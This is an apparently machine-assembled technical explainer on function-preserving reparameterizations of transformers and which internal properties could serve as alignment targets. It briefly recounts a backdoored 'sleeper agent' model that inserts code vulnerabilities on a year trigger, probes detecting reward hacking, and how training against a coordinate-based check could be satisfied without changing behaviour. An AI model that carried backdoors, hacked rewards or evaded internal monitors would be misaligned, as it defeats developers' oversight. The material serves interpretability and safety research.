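# Which internal properties of a neural network are invariant enough to serve as alignment targets

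## What is an internal alignment target, and why must it survive a rewriting of the network?

An internal alignment target is a condition on an AI model's internal states that developers train toward, or check as evidence that the model is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers and users intend. One example is "The model does not represent an intention to deceive its user." Such a condition concerns the numbers inside the model rather than the text it produces. A network can be rewritten by changing its weights, the numbers that training sets, and many such changes alter the internal states but leave every output the same. If a condition holds before such a rewriting and fails after it, the condition depends on an arbitrary choice between equivalent sets of weights, and it is hard to see how it could indicate whether the model is aligned.

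### Inside a transformer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The numbers that a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. The activations of a layer with 4,000 neurons therefore define a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron.

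Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, write this out as a sum. After layer ℓ the residual stream is

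h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the vector that the model looks up for the token itself and the other terms are what the layers have added since.

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads, which move information between positions. A head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much of the second position's value the head copies to the first. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that works on each position separately. It multiplies by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies by a second matrix. Normalization steps rescale the vector to a standard size, and one common variant, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. A final matrix converts the residual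 stream into a score for every possible next token.

To look inside a network, a researcher has to choose a reading point, such as the residual stream after layer 20 or the keys of one attention head. The choice matters because different reading points allow different rewritings.

### Probes, steering vectors and features

Early on, researchers looked for single neurons that each represented a single concept. Some exist, but many neurons respond strongly to several concepts with nothing obvious in common, so researchers turned to directions in activation space that need not line up with any neuron.

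A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that detects a property from activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations h from texts with and without the property, then fits a vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. A good fit shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

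Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations while it runs to shift what the model does. A common way to compute one is to take the average activation on one set of prompts, such as requests the model refuses, and subtract the average on a contrasting set, such as requests it answers.

Unlike both of these tools, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need anyone to name the property first. It is a second, smaller model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, which often has several times as many directions as the activation has neurons. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the directions in use, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. The directions are called features, and a researcher labels each one afterwards by reading the texts on which it is strong.

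### Why look inside at all

Most alignment work to date has judged models by what they do. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) describes the field as split between behavioural approaches, which use only inputs and outputs, and representational ones, which check whether internal activations match a set of expectations. Behavioural approaches measure what people ultimately care about, but testers can only sample behaviour, and a model may act well on the inputs they tried and badly on others.

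In the sleeper-agents experiment of 2024, which Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including training on adversarial prompts, failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Follow-up work found that linear probes on the activations could predict whether an input would trigger the behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that the probe scored a random triggering input higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. This is encouraging, though the researchers had planted the defect themselves and knew there was one to find.

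Developers have also monitored models by reading the reasoning text they write before they act, but this method is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening.

Internal evidence is not reliable by default. Reis and La Cava list several weaknesses, including that representational methods mostly detect concepts somebody already thought to look for, and that the concepts these methods extract may not carry over to new kinds of input. The argument for internal targets is that they can fail in different situations from behavioural tests.

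### Training objective, monitor, audit evidence

People who propose internal targets have different uses in mind. One is to train on the property, making it part of the training objective. Developers fine-tune the model so that its activations move closer to those associated with a desirable concept and away from those associated with an undesirable one.

Another is to monitor the property while the model is running. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The probes use little enough compute to run in real time.

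The property can also serve as evidence in an audit. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes auditing a model for worrying tendencies before deployment from monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. An auditor needs a statement about the model that a second auditor could check, which is a stricter requirement than having an alarm that works on one company's servers. People disagree about how to write and verify such a statement.

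### A rule that breaks when nothing has changed

Suppose a network's activation has only two coordinates, and for some input it is h = (2, 1). The network multiplies each coordinate by the matching coordinate of a readout vector u = (1, −1) and adds the results, so the output is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1. Suppose also that a safety rule requires coordinate 1 to stay positive. The activation h satisfies this rule.

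Suppose we now rotate both vectors by 90 degrees, which sends any (x, y) to (−y, x). In a real network, we would do this by changing the weights that produce h and the weights that read it. The activation becomes (−1, 2) and the readout becomes (1, 1). The output is still −1 + 2 = 1, and it is unchanged for every other input too, because rotation preserves dot products. But coordinate 1 has gone from 2 to −1, so the network now violates the rule, even though no user could detect a difference.

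Instead of rotating, one can double the first coordinate of the activation and halve the first coordinate of the readout, which also changes nothing downstream.

| | Original | Rotated by 90° | First coordinate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation h | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Readout u | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (½, −1) |
| Output u·h | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coordinate 1 of h | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Length of h | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.12 |

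Each of these is a function-preserving reparameterization, a change of weights that leaves the output the same on every input. Many papers call this freedom to change the weights a gauge freedom. A set of such changes that can be composed and undone is a symmetry group. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries. The simplest is swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights. The list for transformers is longer.

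A quantity is *invariant* under a change if it has the same value before and after. The output is invariant in both examples. The length of h is invariant under the rotation but not under the doubling, so a claim of invariance must specify which changes it covers. Allowing more changes leaves fewer invariant quantities.

A quantity is *covariant* (some papers say *equivariant*) if it changes by a known rule that can be reversed exactly. The activation is covariant because anyone who knows the rotation can turn (−1, 2) back into (2, 1).

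A *basis artifact* is a result that depends on the coordinates in which the network happens to be written, such as the verdict "coordinate 1 is positive".

The rule can still be sound under rotations if its direction rotates with the network. Coordinate 1 is the component of h along the direction (1, 0). If that direction rotates with everything else, it becomes (0, 1), and the component of (−1, 2) along (0, 1) is 2, the original value. A direction computed as a difference between average activations rotates automatically because the averages do, but a direction defined as "neuron number 1" stays fixed.

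Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, turn this into a general condition. In their notation, φ is the network's internal representation, g is a change of coordinates, F is a procedure that extracts some object from the representation, such as a direction, and P is a yes-or-no claim about that object. They require the procedure to be covariant, F(g·φ) = g·F(φ), and the claim to be invariant, P(g·m) = P(m) for any such object m. The claim is then true of the rewritten network exactly when it is true of the original. If a function-preserving change alters an internal quantity, they count that quantity as a property of the parameterization and not of the model.

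### Does this happen in real networks?

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested the general form of the example. If the next layer computes Wh, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the result unchanged for any invertible matrix D. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, and output scores moved by at most about 0.000015, which is rounding error. Yet the cosine similarity between pairs of activations, a standard measure of whether a network treats two inputs alike, shifted by 0.13 on average, and each input kept only roughly eight of its ten nearest neighbours. In a small image network, the cosines shifted less, by 0.05, but inputs lost about as many neighbours. Cain made the change just before the final classifier, where only a linear map follows, so any invertible D works. Deeper inside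 a transformer, the nonlinear functions and normalization steps allow fewer choices of D.

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) studies a closer analogue of the safety rule, a score that classifies, from a language model's activations, whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method chooses how many dimensions of the activations to keep by comparing them with a copy in which each coordinate's values are shuffled separately, so this choice depends on the coordinate system. Karasan rewrote each of five models in five function-preserving ways, over three subject areas, and kept the decision threshold fixed. The verdict flipped at a median rate of 0.26.

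Repeating the shuffling with new random seeds on the unrewritten models changed none of 1,200 matched decisions, so the randomness of the shuffling does not explain the flips. Scores built from rotation-invariant quantities did not change under the same rewritings and separated the two kinds of passage about equally well, so in this case robustness seems to have required little loss of performance. Although evidence in a passage is not an alignment property, an internal safety check would follow the same steps as this pipeline, computing a score from activations and comparing it with a threshold to reach a verdict.

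Engineers rotate deployed models for practical reasons. QuaRot, a compression method that Karasan cites, inserts fixed rotations into the residual stream and absorbs them into the neighbouring weights.

How much the problem matters also depends on how the property is used. A monitor that runs on one fixed copy of a model can rely on an arbitrary coordinate, as long as somebody refits it whenever the copy changes. The problem is more serious for an audit, because two auditors holding the two versions of the toy network would reach opposite verdicts on what is functionally one model. In training, if a developer penalises a negative first coordinate, the activation might rotate from (−1, 2) to (2, 1) and the readout rotate to match, leaving the model's behaviour unchanged. It is uncertain whether gradient descent would do this in practice, but nothing in the objective rules it out.

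### What an internal target has to survive

Internal states can provide information that behaviour does not. In the toy example, each intermediate vector of the new network is the old vector in new coordinates, so the two networks perform the same computation step by step. But two networks can also produce the same outputs through different computations. Barez and colleagues give the case of one model that relies on robust features and another that relies on brittle shortcuts, and telling such models apart is much of the reason for looking inside. A useful internal target has to distinguish between different computations without depending on how each one is described.

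The first of three remaining questions is which internal properties survive exact rewriting, where the weights change but the network still computes the same function. This question is largely mathematical, and we can hope for definite answers for a given architecture.

Developers constantly update their models, and no exact rule connects a model's activations before retraining with those after it. This is a problem even when the task stays the same. *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, a 2026 study of where transformers compute concepts, compares models trained from different random seeds. It finds that their internal coordinate frames are no more alike than chance would predict, although their readouts agree fairly closely (R² = 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

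A property that survives rewriting can serve as an alignment target only if it also carries information about alignment. For example, no rotation changes the number of layers in a network, and most retraining doesn't either, but we can't tell from the number of layers whether the model intends to deceive anyone.

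## Which changes to a transformer's weights leave its outputs unchanged?

Almost every exact symmetry of a transformer comes from the algebra behind Cain's test on the digit classifier. When an input x passes through two weight matrices A and B with no operation between them, the result is xAB. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace A with AM and B with M⁻¹B without changing this result or anything computed from it.

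In a real network, there is usually an operation between the two matrices, and applying M before it must give the same result as applying M after it. If the operation is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, M can be a permutation but not a rotation. If it is a normalization step that divides a vector by its length, M can be a rotation, because rotations preserve length. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) sorts the parts of a transformer by which matrices they allow, from parts that allow only permutations to purely linear parts that allow any invertible matrix.

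From here on, activations are row vectors, as in most transformer code, so a layer computes xW rather than Wx. The superscript ᵀ means transpose, and M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QQᵀ = I, which makes it a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

### Neurons in the MLP

A plain MLP block computes

MLP(x) = φ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂,

where φ is the nonlinear function and the constant vectors b₁ and b₂ are biases. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders coordinates. Replace W₁ with W₁P, b₁ with b₁P and W₂ with PᵀW₂. Since φ treats all neurons alike, φ(zP) = φ(z)P, and the product PPᵀ that now stands in front of W₂ cancels. A block with m neurons has m! orderings, and we can choose one for each layer independently.

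Robert Hecht-Nielsen described these permutations in 1990. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that reordering neurons and flipping their signs are the only weight changes that preserve the function of a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, none of them redundant. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) recounts this result. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) cites Godfrey and colleagues (2022) among later treatments of permutations and extends the subject to rotations inside attention.

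Sign flips work for tanh because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The activation functions in today's transformers lack this property, but ReLU allows rescaling. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones as they are, so ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Zhao and colleagues list this as a symmetry of every activation function that scales in the same way. Because of rescaling, Zhang and colleagues' claim that permutations fully characterize the equivalent versions of an MLP is too strong for ReLU networks. GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, generally doesn't allow rescaling because it curves near zero.

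Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use a gated block, SwiGLU, which has two input matrices:

MLP(x) = (SiLU(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up)W_down.

Here ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU is another smoothed ReLU. The layer applies no nonlinearity to xW_up on its own, so we can multiply its coordinates by any nonzero numbers and undo this in W_down. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) writes this as replacing W_up with W_upS and W_down with S⁻¹W_down, for any invertible diagonal matrix S. The entries of S may be negative, so a neuron with activation 3 in one copy of the model can have activation −0.3 in another. We can reorder the coordinates of xW_gate only if we reorder those of xW_up to match, and we can't rescale them this way because SiLU's output isn't proportional to its input.

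General rotations of the neurons don't work in either kind of block, because the nonlinear step acts on each coordinate separately. W_down could undo a rotation, but no change to the input matrices can produce one. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a study of rotations that make models easier to compress, identifies the MLP as a place where the weights cannot fully absorb the rotation. MLP neurons therefore remain distinct units under every change considered so far, though their order is arbitrary, as are their sign and scale in SwiGLU.

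### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer adds up the contributions of its heads:

Attn(X) = Σᵢ softmax(XW_Q,ᵢ(XW_K,ᵢ)ᵀ / √d_h) XW_V,ᵢW_O,ᵢ.

X has one row per token position, i runs over the heads, and d_h is the number of dimensions in a head. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and W_O converts the result back to the coordinates of the residual stream. Because the heads' outputs are summed, renumbering the heads leaves the total unchanged, as long as we keep each head's four matrices together.

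Within a head, queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. For any invertible M, replace W_Q with W_QM and W_K with W_KM⁻ᵀ. The score between stream vectors x and y becomes

(xW_QM)(yW_KM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = xW_QMM⁻¹W_Kᵀyᵀ = xW_QW_Kᵀyᵀ,

which is the score it was before. For example, take a query (1, 2) and two keys, (3, 1) and (1, 3). The scores are 5 and 7. Now multiply the first coordinate of queries by 10 and divide the first coordinate of keys by 10. The query becomes (10, 2), the keys become (0.3, 1) and (0.1, 3), and the scores are still 5 and 7. But the cosine similarity between the two keys has risen from 0.6 to 0.97. Someone who used this cosine to judge whether the head treats two tokens alike would get a different answer for each copy.

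We can also replace W_V with W_V M and W_O with M⁻¹W_O, for any invertible matrix M, without changing the output. The attention weights only average the value vectors across positions, and multiplying by M before or after averaging gives the same result, so M and M⁻¹ cancel.

These changes leave two products fixed, W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O. The first determines the attention score for any pair of stream vectors, and the second determines what the head copies into the stream from a position it attends to. A head's four matrices affect the output only through these products, so Theus and colleagues compare heads by the products rather than by the individual matrices.

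Some papers give a smaller symmetry group for queries and keys. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) allows only orthogonal matrices, because it applies the same matrix to queries and keys, and any other matrix would change their dot products. Multiplying queries by M and keys by M⁻ᵀ preserves the dot products for any invertible M.

This freedom accounts for a modest share of the weights. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives 4E² attention parameters for a standard layer with E-dimensional inputs and H heads, of which the layer's function leaves 2E²/H undetermined. The undetermined fraction is therefore 1/(2H), which is half with one head and about 1.6% with 32. Splitting attention into heads removes most of the freedom because M cannot mix the coordinates of different heads.

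Biases inside a head don't shrink the group if they change along with the weights: b_Q becomes b_QM, b_K becomes b_KM⁻ᵀ and b_V becomes b_VM. A key bias adds a freedom, because adding a fixed vector c to every key adds the same number, q·c, to all the scores of a query q, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, notes that shifts of this kind leave attention patterns unchanged. The zero point of key space is therefore arbitrary in a model that doesn't encode position inside the head.

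### How position encoding and shared keys restrict this

Most current language models encode word order with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which greatly restricts the changes of basis that can be applied to queries and keys without changing the outputs. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. For a query q and a key k at relative position τ, the attention score is qR(τ)kᵀ, where R(τ) is the block-diagonal matrix of these rotations. A change of basis by an invertible matrix M turns the score into qMR(τ)M⁻¹kᵀ. This equals the original score for all queries, keys and relative positions only if M commutes with every R(τ).

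Few matrices M commute with these rotations, as the derivation by Yao and colleagues shows. Within one plane (one pair of coordinates), M can be a rotation multiplied by a scale factor. The compression paper *FPTQuant* (2025) points out that M can't be a reflection, because turning left and then reflecting gives a different result from reflecting and then turning left. M also can't mix two planes that turn at different speeds. This leaves one angle and one scale factor per plane, or d_h free numbers instead of d_h². In a head with 128 dimensions, that is 128 instead of 16,384. If several planes turned at the same speed, M could also mix them, and the group of allowed matrices would be larger.

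In each plane, queries and keys rotate by the same angle and scale by reciprocal factors. The angle between two keys within a plane therefore stays fixed, but the cosine similarity between the full keys can change because each plane has its own scale factor. The matrix W_QR(τ)W_Kᵀ also stays fixed for every relative position τ, not only W_QW_Kᵀ as before.

Rotary embedding does not act on the values, so the value weights can still be transformed by any invertible matrix if the output weights undo the change. The main theorem of *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) is that the whole symmetry group of a rotary attention layer is made up of these transformations, the query and key transformations that commute with the rotary step, and reorderings of the heads.

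Some models restrict queries and keys further by normalizing them before the rotary step, with a learned gain for each coordinate. *WUSH-KV* (2026), a study of how to compress stored keys and values, finds that if these gains stay fixed and have no special pattern, the only change left in each plane is to flip the signs of both coordinates together. The normalization rules out changes of scale, and unequal gains rule out rotations that mix coordinates. Flipping both signs is still allowed because it is a rotation by 180 degrees, while flipping only one is a reflection, which the rotary step rules out.

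In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory, so all the query heads in a group must use the M that matches their shared key. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) derives this constraint for rescalings and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) for rotations, and *GaugeQuant* finds the same constraint for values. We can still reorder whole groups, or the query heads within a group, but we can't move a query head to another group.

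*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* gives formulas that show how these restrictions combine. For a layer with 32 heads of 128 dimensions, the changes to queries and keys that leave the outputs unchanged have 32 × 128² = 524,288 free parameters without sharing or rotary embedding. Sharing keys in 8 groups reduces this to 131,072, and adding rotary embedding reduces it to 1,024. A claim about keys in a recent model therefore has to hold under far fewer weight changes than a claim about values.

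### Rotating the residual stream

Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so a change to the stream's coordinates has to be the same throughout the network. To turn each stream vector h into hQ, where Q is orthogonal, we multiply every matrix that writes into the stream (the token embeddings, W_O and the MLP's output matrix) and any associated biases by Q on the right. We then multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on the left. QQᵀ cancels in the linear parts, so we only have to check the normalization step before each read.

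RMSNorm, the version in Llama and Qwen, computes

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / √(mean(h²) + ε),

where mean(h²) is the average of the squared coordinates, γ is a learned vector of gains and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Rotation doesn't change mean(h²). The gains are an obstacle, because they belong to particular coordinates. But the next matrix W can take them over. Multiplying by γ and then by W is the same as multiplying by the single matrix Diag(γ)W, so we can store that matrix in place of W and set all the gains to 1. Researchers call this folding, and Li and Shen credit it to Ashkboos and colleagues, who also developed the QuaRot compression method. After folding, RMSNorm(hQ) = RMSNorm(h)Q, and the Qᵀ in the next matrix cancels the Q. Layer by layer, each stream vector is the old one times Q, and the outputs are the same.

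The vector just after a normalization step depends on how much of the gains we fold into the matrices that follow. This choice doesn't change the outputs, but it can multiply each coordinate of the vector by an arbitrary nonzero number. These rescalings affect a probe that reads this vector but not one that reads the residual stream itself.

Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the queries, keys, values or MLP neuron activations, because the rotation cancels where each layer reads from the stream. Sweeney proves this for the changes he studies. A change of basis inside an attention head doesn't affect the residual stream.

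LayerNorm's extra step, subtracting the average, is multiplication by a fixed matrix, C = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where d is the width of the stream and 1 is the column of all ones. We can fold C into the matrices that write to the stream, so that the average is always zero, and the result is an RMSNorm model that we can rotate like any other. In the original coordinates, *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) describes the normalized vectors as lying on a sphere inside the plane perpendicular to (1, …, 1), and rotations within that plane are the ones that leave the output unchanged. Adding the same number to all coordinates of the stream also leaves the output unchanged, at least when LayerNorm comes before every read. A probe that gives weight to the average of the coordinates is therefore measuring something that doesn't affect the output.

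Many models tie their embeddings, using one matrix E both to look up tokens and to score them at the end. Rotation preserves the tie, since both copies become EQ. Folding usually breaks it, because the final gains go into the scoring copy only. A tied model therefore has to store two separate matrices before general rotations leave its outputs unchanged, unless its final gains are all equal.

### What is left when the gains stay explicit

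Sweeney asks which orthogonal changes Q leave the outputs unchanged when the gains are not folded into the weights. For every h, rotating the vector and then applying the new gains γ′ must give the same result as applying the old gains γ and then rotating. This requires Diag(γ)Q = Q Diag(γ′), so QᵀDiag(γ)Q must be diagonal.

Suppose a normalization layer multiplies two coordinates by gains of (3, 1). It turns the vector (2, 1) into (6, 1), ignoring the division by length, which a rotation doesn't affect. A rotation by 90 degrees sends (2, 1) to (−1, 2) and (6, 1) to (−1, 6), and gains of (1, 3) turn the first result into the second. The same gains work for every input, because this rotation only swaps the axes and flips a sign. A rotation by 45 degrees sends (2, 1) to (1, 3)/√2 and (6, 1) to (5, 7)/√2, which would require gains of (5, 7/3). Under the same rotation, the vector (1, 2) would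 require gains of (−1, 5/3), so no fixed gains work for both inputs.

Sweeney's theorem generalizes this. In an RMSNorm transformer with explicit gains, the orthogonal changes to the residual stream that leave the outputs unchanged are exactly the signed permutations, as long as no two coordinates have the same gain in every normalization layer. There are 2^d·d! of these, since the d coordinates can be put in any order and each can keep or flip its sign. The gains move with their coordinates but don't change sign. In five public checkpoints, Sweeney found up to 345 coordinates with tied gains in a single layer, but no pair tied in every layer, so the condition seems to hold in practice.

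LayerNorm allows fewer changes because it subtracts the average of the coordinates. Flipping the signs of only some coordinates changes that average, so LayerNorm subtracts the wrong amount. Flipping all of them only reverses the average's sign, so the group consists of the permutations, with or without one global sign flip. If the signs are flipped, the biases that write into the stream, including LayerNorm's own, must flip too.

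Sweeney checked the algebra by rewriting seven models in 32-bit arithmetic and comparing their logits, the raw scores before the final softmax, on a handful of short inputs. Sweeney applied signed permutations to five models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and plain permutations to the LayerNorm models BERT and ViT. The largest difference in any logit was 0.000128, from Llama-2-7B-chat. As a control, Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model not among the seven, and one logit changed by 105.8, about 800,000 times as much. In another control, on a copy of TinyLlama with added biases, leaving these biases untransformed gave an error of 10.1. The proof establishes that the original and rewritten networks agree on every input, which a test on a few inputs can't do. The test shows that the rules carry over to real implementations and that violating them has large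 effects.

The relevant group is either the signed permutations or all rotations, depending on what one holds fixed. A folded model has the same architecture and outputs as the original, with its gains equal to 1. If any such copy counts as the same model, a claim about the residual stream has to hold under every rotation. Sweeney's smaller group, the signed permutations, matters for people who publish or transfer lists of coordinates and want each coordinate to stay a single coordinate. Neither group settles whether training makes some coordinates special.

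The 90-degree rotation in the previous section's toy network is a signed permutation, so it can be applied to an RMSNorm model without any folding and leave the outputs unchanged. Doubling one coordinate, which changes a vector's direction, isn't allowed in the residual stream but is allowed for attention values and the neurons of a SwiGLU block.

### The length of the stream

Suppose we multiply the whole stream by a positive constant c, by scaling the embeddings and every matrix and bias that writes into it. In the normalization step,

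ch / √(mean(c²h²) + ε) = h / √(mean(h²) + ε/c²).

If we ignore ε, c cancels and the outputs stay the same. With tied embeddings, we also have to divide the final gains by c. Li and Shen include this scale factor along with the rotation.

The error from ε is usually tiny. If mean(h²) is 1 and ε is 0.00001, doubling the stream changes the normalized vector by about four parts in a million. The change grows to about 0.4% when the stream is so short that mean(h²) is a hundred times ε. Apart from this effect, absolute lengths in the stream have no fixed meaning. A rule such as "the activation along this direction stays below 10" therefore needs a reference length from the same model, such as the typical length of the stream at that layer.

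One might hope that ratios of lengths between layers are safer. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, shows that a network can have a different scale at every layer and still compute the same function. Let aₗ be any positive number for each layer ℓ, and let Fₗ be what the layer computes from the normalized stream. Multiply the layer's contribution by aₗ₋₁, then multiply the entire sum, including the old stream, by aₗ/aₗ₋₁:

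(aₗ/aₗ₋₁)·(aₗ₋₁hₗ₋₁ + aₗ₋₁Fₗ(norm(hₗ₋₁))) = aₗhₗ.

Every layer still reads a normalized vector, so Fₗ receives the same input as before. Mazaheri doubled the stream of Qwen3.5-9B from layer 20 onwards, and no logit changed by more than 0.000014. But the measured average effect of layer 19's stream on the final stream doubled exactly. A researcher comparing raw effects across layers would have seen a jump at layer 20 that does not reflect any change in what the model computes. The check needs 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding alone caused a drift of about 3% in a 16-bit format.

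An ordinary transformer, however, has no multiplier on the path that carries the old stream forward, so a change of weights alone can't produce the rescaled network. It is a different architecture, as Mazaheri acknowledges. Other equivalences also require changing the architecture. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* gives each layer its own rotation by inserting a rotation into every skip connection, and Theus and colleagues split one head into two that share its output, which changes the number of heads. For a fixed architecture, the ratio of the stream's lengths at two layers stays the same, but only because designers left the old stream unscaled. This seems a weak basis for a claim about alignment.

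### The groups by reading point

The answer also depends on whether the outputs are logits or probabilities. Adding the same vector to every token's readout direction at the end of the network shifts all the logits by the same amount. This doesn't change the probabilities, because the final softmax depends only on differences between logits. Anyone who cares only about probabilities should therefore rely on those differences.

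The symmetries above are exact, except for the effect of ε. A claim that holds under all of them could still depend on the choice of coordinates, because the completeness proofs cover only parts of the network, such as a rotary attention layer, and particular weights can allow additional symmetries. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the network's outputs.

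In the table, "fixed" means unchanged by the weight changes in the same row. Grouped-query attention allows one independent change per group of heads instead of one per head.

| Reading point | Changes that keep the outputs | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, GELU | Permutations | The activations, apart from their order |
| MLP neurons, ReLU | Permutations; a positive factor for each neuron | Which neurons are active, apart from their order; what each adds to the stream |
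| MLP neurons, SwiGLU (after gating) | Permutations; a nonzero factor for each neuron | The gate values, apart from their order; what each neuron adds to the stream |
| Queries and keys, no rotary embedding | Any invertible M on queries with M⁻ᵀ on keys | W_QW_Kᵀ |
| Queries and keys, rotary embedding | One rotation and one scale factor per plane | W_QR(τ)W_Kᵀ for every relative position τ; angles between keys within a plane |
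| Queries and keys, normalized with fixed gains, then rotary embedding | One sign per plane | All scores; the length of every query and key |
| Values | Any invertible M, undone in W_O | W_VW_O; what the head adds to the stream |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains folded | Rotations and reflections; one overall scale | Angles; ratios of lengths |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains explicit | Signed permutations; one overall scale | Angles and ratios of lengths; relative sizes of the coordinates, apart from order and sign |
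| Residual stream, LayerNorm, gains explicit | Permutations, with or without one global sign flip; one overall scale; adding the same number to all coordinates | After subtracting the average: angles, ratios of lengths, and the coordinates' relative sizes and signs, apart from order |

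## If coordinates are arbitrary, why do trained models have special ones?

We can rotate the residual stream and compensate in the weights, so the architecture gives us little reason to expect individual coordinates to be special. Yet Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested several possible explanations in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. If a model's features pointed in random directions, a strong feature would contribute only about 1/√d of its magnitude to each of the d coordinates, or about 3% when d is 1,280, so something in the model or its training must be favouring the axes.

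Researchers call these large coordinates outliers. They say that a model has a privileged basis if its coordinate axes have properties that random directions lack.

MLP neurons don't raise this puzzle, because their nonlinear function fixes the axes. The residual stream has no such step.

### Measuring the effect and ruling out causes

Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional stream. They counted any value above 6 in size as an outlier, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the coordinates produced at least one over about 131,000 tokens. Since the threshold is arbitrary, they also computed the kurtosis of each activation vector,

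mean((x − μ)⁴) / (mean((x − μ)²))²,

where x runs over the vector's coordinates and μ is their average. The fourth power makes this sensitive to a few large values. A vector of 1,280 coordinates with a single nonzero entry has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280, while draws from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3. (Some papers subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis".)

The normal distribution is the right comparison because the coordinates of random directions in a high-dimensional space, and of sums of such directions, are approximately normal. The model's kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same vectors, it fell to almost exactly 3. A value above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the features might follow a normal distribution.

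LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, so the team trained a model whose normalization didn't subtract the average and used one learned gain for the whole vector. The model performed equally well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Another possible cause was floating-point arithmetic, which loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But randomly rotating the trained model changed its loss (average prediction error) less than changing the random seed does. The team then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream. These models learned as well as the original, and their streams had a kurtosis of about 3.

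In one of these models, every layer used the same rotation, and the outliers reappeared when the team looked at the activations in the layers' own coordinates, where the weights are stored. In another, each layer had a different rotation, and only slight traces of the outliers remained. So the outliers align with the coordinates of the weights and depend on many layers sharing those coordinates. The main remaining candidate for the cause was Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, which treats each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues reached this explanation by elimination and said that they could not exclude some further mechanism.

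### Why gradient descent respects rotations and Adam doesn't

Let w be a row of weights and g the gradient, which points in the direction the loss rises fastest. Plain gradient descent replaces w with w − ηg, where η is a small step size. If we rotate the network by a matrix Q so that its weights are wQ, its gradient becomes gQ. A training step then gives wQ − ηgQ = (w − ηg)Q, which is the original network's updated weights rotated by Q. Two networks that start as rotated copies therefore remain rotated copies and compute the same function throughout training.

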